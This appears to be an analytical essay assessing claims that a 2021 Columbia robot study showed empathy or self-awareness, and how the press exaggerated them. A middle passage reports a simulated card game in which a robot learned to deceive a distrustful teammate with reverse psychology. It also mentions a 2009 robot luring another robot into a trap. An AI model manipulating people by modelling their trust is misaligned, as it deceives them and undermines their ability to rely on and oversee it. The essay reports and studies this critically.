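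Lipson made the claim without the "perhaps" in Columbia Engineering Magazine's *Perspective Shift*, where he said that empathy begins with seeing the world from another person's point of view, "and that's what our robot did". The two-circle test could not establish this, because the observer could also have succeeded by working out which circle the actor could reach. In Yale Scientific's *Robotic Theory of Mind*, Lipson went further and called the result a first step towards machines that can model themselves and have some self-awareness. He added, "We're on a path towards more complex ideas, like feelings and emotions."

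Craig (2021), in *Self-Aware Robots?*, an article for Columbia Magazine, reports that the team suspects the way the observer finds patterns of movement could be the basis of self-awareness, though it does not claim the observer is self-aware. Chen told him that at the "crucial moment" the observing robot "essentially says to itself" that the actor below cannot see a dot that the observer can. But the network only turns one image into another, and Chen and his colleagues did not look inside it for any representation of what the actor sees.

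### Does "empathy" fit?

Psychologists do not agree on a definition of empathy. In *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction*, Park and Whang (2022) reviewed 92 studies of empathy in people, virtual characters and robots. They found that many researchers divide it into affective empathy, an instinctive reaction to another's emotional state, and cognitive empathy, which means taking another's perspective and working out what they think or feel.

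Neither the actor nor the observer has emotions, so the study has nothing to do with affective empathy. Cognitive empathy fits better, because Chen's phrase about the partner's shoes describes perspective taking. But Park and Whang cite Zaki, who counts perspective taking as empathy only if the observer shares the other's experience. By that definition, the observer would have no empathy even if it tracked the actor's view perfectly.

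Park and Whang accept cognitive empathy, but their version demands more than the two-circle test. They describe perspective taking as trying to imagine another's point of view while suppressing one's own. In their example, a robot notices that someone looks tired, considers that it is exam week and concludes that the person has probably slept too little. The 2021 observer works out at most that a box is in the way. It may also have had no assumption of its own to suppress, since the successful version's training included hidden circles from the start.

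The observer also lacks empathy in Premack and Woodruff's sense, because it never moves or looks for food and so cannot base its predictions on what it would do in the actor's place. "Perspective taking" would have been a more accurate term for what Chen and Lipson had in mind, although the experiment did not establish perspective taking either.

### From predicting others to self-awareness

Lipson's other work helps explain his remark about self-awareness. He told Yale Scientific that robots will need social intelligence to become part of society, and he defines social intelligence as the ability to read other agents and understand what they are planning. He connects this ability with self-models, which he had discussed at length in 2019 in Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?*.

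Lipson holds that any system that can simulate itself is self-aware to some degree, which depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches. His lab had just built a robot arm that made 1,000 random movements over more than 30 hours and learned a model of its own body from them. With this model, it could put small balls into a cup and write with a marker without specific training for either task. When the researchers fitted a deformed part, the arm could detect the problem because its position no longer matched its predictions. It then corrected its model with about a tenth of the original practice.

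Lipson told Quanta Magazine that the lab was also working on robots that model their own cognitive processes, and that he expected the two lines of work to converge. Predicting another robot could plausibly help a robot model its own cognition, because a method that can learn another agent's controller might also learn the robot's own. In the paper, Chen and colleagues make the reverse connection, calling self-models a key step towards understanding others. Both could be true, but the 2021 experiment doesn't test either, because the observer has no model of itself.

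Lipson told Quanta Magazine that he studies self-awareness in robots because a robot acts, senses and has a boundary, so there is a self to simulate. By that standard, the observer is not a good candidate for self-awareness, because it senses through its camera but its predictions do not change anything it sees.

Lipson's definition lets him measure self-awareness by comparing the robot's self-model with one that an engineer wrote by hand. He concedes that philosophers may not consider this real self-awareness. He offers no such measure for feelings and emotions in either interview. He told Quanta Magazine that it is "completely a leap of faith" to believe that this work will eventually lead to human-level cognition.

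### The warning about manipulation

Evarts reports that Lipson also worries that robots that can anticipate how people think may learn to manipulate their thoughts. He expects that robots will soon do more than passively follow instructions, and he hopes policymakers will help keep the technology in check. He had reason to take manipulation seriously, since his 2009 observer robot used its predictions to lure another robot into a trap.

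Speaking to Yale Scientific, Chen and Lipson also mentioned privacy, surveillance and unequal access. One of their next questions was whether two robots that model each other would start to deceive each other. Chen was nevertheless optimistic and expected AI to become as ordinary as electricity. He recalled a hotel robot in China that brought the wrong food to his room and could not recognise its mistake. In Freethink's *One robot was able to watch another bot and predict its actions*, he imagined two robots assembling a table, with one fetching a leg that the other could not reach.

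The same kind of prediction can be used to help or to manipulate, and a robot may learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, simulated a card game in which a robot advises its teammate whether to accuse an opponent of cheating. The robot knows whether the opponent has cheated, but the teammate does not know this. The teammate's average trust in the robot is

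T = α / (α + β)

where α grows when the robot's advice proves right and β when it proves wrong. Trust changes only after an accusation.

When Yu and colleagues rewarded the robot only for the team's results, it learned to use reverse psychology. If the teammate distrusted it, the robot gave the opposite of the right advice so that the teammate would reject it and do what the robot wanted. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding the robot's estimate of the teammate's trust to its reward. The teammate was a program, so the experiment shows what a robot might learn to do but not how well reverse psychology would work on people. Still, the robot needed only a rough estimate of the teammate's trust to behave this way, not anything like a full theory of mind.

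### What changed in the press

The paper calls the observer, an overhead camera connected to a neural network, an "observer AI" or "observer agent". The press release almost always calls it a robot. Craig also calls it a robot, though he describes it as little more than a video camera attached to a powerful computer. Freethink describes it as a second robot that sits above the playpen and cannot move. Two robots, one watching the other, sound as if they have a relationship, so it is easier to imagine one empathizing with the other than to imagine empathy in a program that processes camera images.

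Several accounts also attach the 98% success rate to the wrong experiment. The figure is the average for the four behaviours in the main experiment, but Columbia Engineering Magazine reports it after describing the test with two circles. Taub's (2021) IFLScience article, *Researchers Have Developed A Robot With A "Primitive Form Of Empathy"*, does much the same. None of the articles mentions that success on hidden circles fell to little more than half when the observer had not been trained on such cases. This is the best evidence in the study that the observer did not work out the actor's view by itself.

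This also bears on Chen's statement that the observer understood what its partner could see "without being guided". He is right that nobody labelled the circles as visible or hidden, but the training images showed what the actor did when the box hid the nearer circle. In the paper, Chen and colleagues call it "necessary to teach perspective taking" in this way.

Evarts's wording is more accurate than Chen's. She writes that nobody explicitly told the observer about its partner's limited view. Columbia Engineering Magazine changes this to "without prior training" and adds that the observer simply watched its partner for two hours. But the recordings of its partner were its training data. Craig does mention that the observer had seen several hidden dots before it predicted that the actor would ignore them. But he also writes that it predicted paths around obstacles, which the actor never took.

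Piercy (2021) has the boldest headline, *New study proves that robots can show empathy… towards other robots*, in the online magazine Screenshot. Chen and his colleagues had ruled out such proof in the paper. A year later, Park and Whang still knew of no way to measure a robot's capacity for empathy. Piercy is more cautious in the article itself, calling empathy in robots a grey area and noting that the behaviour in the study is much simpler than human behaviour. Freethink writes that the study "could be" the first demonstration of basic empathy in a robot.

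None of these articles quotes an independent expert. Yale Scientific interviewed Lipson and Chen, and Freethink interviewed Chen, while Piercy and Taub relied on the paper and Chen's statement in the press release. A primatologist would probably have asked whether the observer was only reading behaviour.

### How researchers have used the study

In their paper on the card game, Yu and colleagues group the study with DeepMind's ToMnet as work that tests whether a machine can pass a false-belief test but does not use this ability to make decisions. This describes the January study fairly, although Lipson's hide-and-seek robot, which they do not discuss there, used its predictions to choose where to hide.

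They also credit the observer with "some ToM capability" because it did better when the actor's view differed from its own. Only the observer trained on both kinds of scene did better, and by less than two percentage points. There is also a simpler explanation for the difference. When the box blocks the way to the nearer circle, only one circle is left to choose, but when both are accessible, the observer has to judge which is closer and will sometimes get this wrong.

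Researchers had also described Lipson's earlier work generously. Winfield wrote in 2018 that Kim and Lipson's robot learned another robot's "intentions", although it learned a rule that turned light readings into movement. The 2021 study still appears in reference lists, including those of *Robot Learning to Communicate through Projected Visual Abstractions* (2026) and of a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a volume on theory of mind.

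Other researchers have made general criticisms that apply to the study, though they were not responding to it. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mind the Gap* that neural networks may pass theory-of-mind tests by learning shortcuts. Their examples come from other work, including their own experiment, in which a simulated subordinate learned to avoid food that a dominant agent could see. They point out that the subordinate could have done this just by combining the dominant's position and orientation with the food's position.

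Aru and colleagues also note that children acquire theory of mind in everyday life, not by taking the Sally-Anne test over and over. The test then measures what they have learned. The 2021 observer, by contrast, was trained on the same kind of scene that the researchers used to test it. Aru and colleagues recommend training in richer environments with many different tasks. They also suggest removing the part of a network that seems to represent another agent's mind and checking whether the network can still do the task. If it can, that part was not necessary, and the network may have been using a shortcut.

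Aru and colleagues also question how far a purely visual approach could go. Children usually understand that people want different things before they understand false beliefs, and only later grasp that someone may hide what they feel. A network could learn about desires from images because people openly act on what they want. Aru and colleagues think it may be impossible to learn about hidden feelings this way, because the person's behaviour does not reveal them. They also see no evidence that children can develop the later abilities without language. Visual prediction could still be a precursor to theory of mind, but these arguments suggest that improving it would not be enough on its own.

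Chen and colleagues report that they designed their tests using guidelines from Shevlin and Halina's *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (2019). Shevlin and Halina discuss terms such as "theory of mind" and "awareness", which have long histories in the study of humans and animals. They ask AI researchers to respect the standards of evidence psychologists have developed for these terms. They also warn that the terms can suggest that a machine has moral status, and that their familiarity may obscure what is new about the machine.

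Chen and colleagues followed part of this advice. They borrowed a test from psychology, and "theory of behaviour" is a suitably modest name for what they studied. But Shevlin and Halina also point to tests that require an animal to draw on its own experience, like the one with the buckets, and the 2021 study has no such test.

Shevlin and Halina show how researchers could present a result like this without claiming too much. They write that psychologists would call ToMnet's success behaviour reading, and they consider it important for that reason. Psychologists had long suspected that an animal could pass a false-belief test by reading behaviour alone, but could not demonstrate it because they never knew everything the animal had learned. ToMnet showed that a machine could do it. Chen and Lipson could have made a similar case for their observer, which learned to predict the effects of a blocked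 view from images alone.

Shevlin and Halina advise researchers to avoid words that people readily associate with human abilities and moral status. "Empathy" is such a word, though it is not one of their examples. They do not hold researchers responsible for sensational reporting, but in this case Chen and Lipson used the word themselves. Shevlin and Halina add that policymakers often cannot tell whether researchers are using such a word in an everyday or a technical sense. This is awkward for Lipson, who wants policymakers to keep the technology in check.

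Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, objects to building social robots around theory of mind, though he does not discuss Lipson's experiments. He argues that people seldom work out each other's hidden thoughts before they respond. Someone who raises a hand in a corridor may or may not be greeting you, and what the gesture means depends partly on how you react. He concludes that a robot should learn by taking part, and treat each of its actions as a way to find out what is going on.

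The 2021 observer clearly fits what Jung opposes, since it watches from above and never takes part. Kim and Lipson's 2009 observer was closer to his ideal in one respect, because it moved the light to see how the actor would respond. But Jung's argument is about social meaning, and a robot that only needs to stay out of another's way may not need social meaning. He accepts that theory of mind has led to major advances in robotics, and expects its limits to show in more complex social situations.

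### Predicting people

Lipson had told Yale Scientific that people constantly read each other's faces to see what others are thinking. In 2024, his group published a Science Robotics study of a robot face that predicts when a person is about to smile, so that it can smile at the same time. The study extended the group's work on prediction from robots with fixed programs to people.

It also comes closer to affective empathy, at least on the surface. Park and Whang describe how copying someone's expression can change the observer's emotional state, so a robot that imitated a cheerful face would become cheerful itself. But a robot can match a smile without its emotional state changing, and without knowing why the person is smiling or whether they are happy. Accurate timing would therefore be good evidence that the robot can read faces, but not that it understands what people think or feel.

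In November 2026, Lipson appeared on the first episode of the podcast *Moonshot*. Columbia Engineering (2026) says the topics included creativity, the difficulty of AI for physical machines and how engineers might design things with AI, but does not mention theory of mind.
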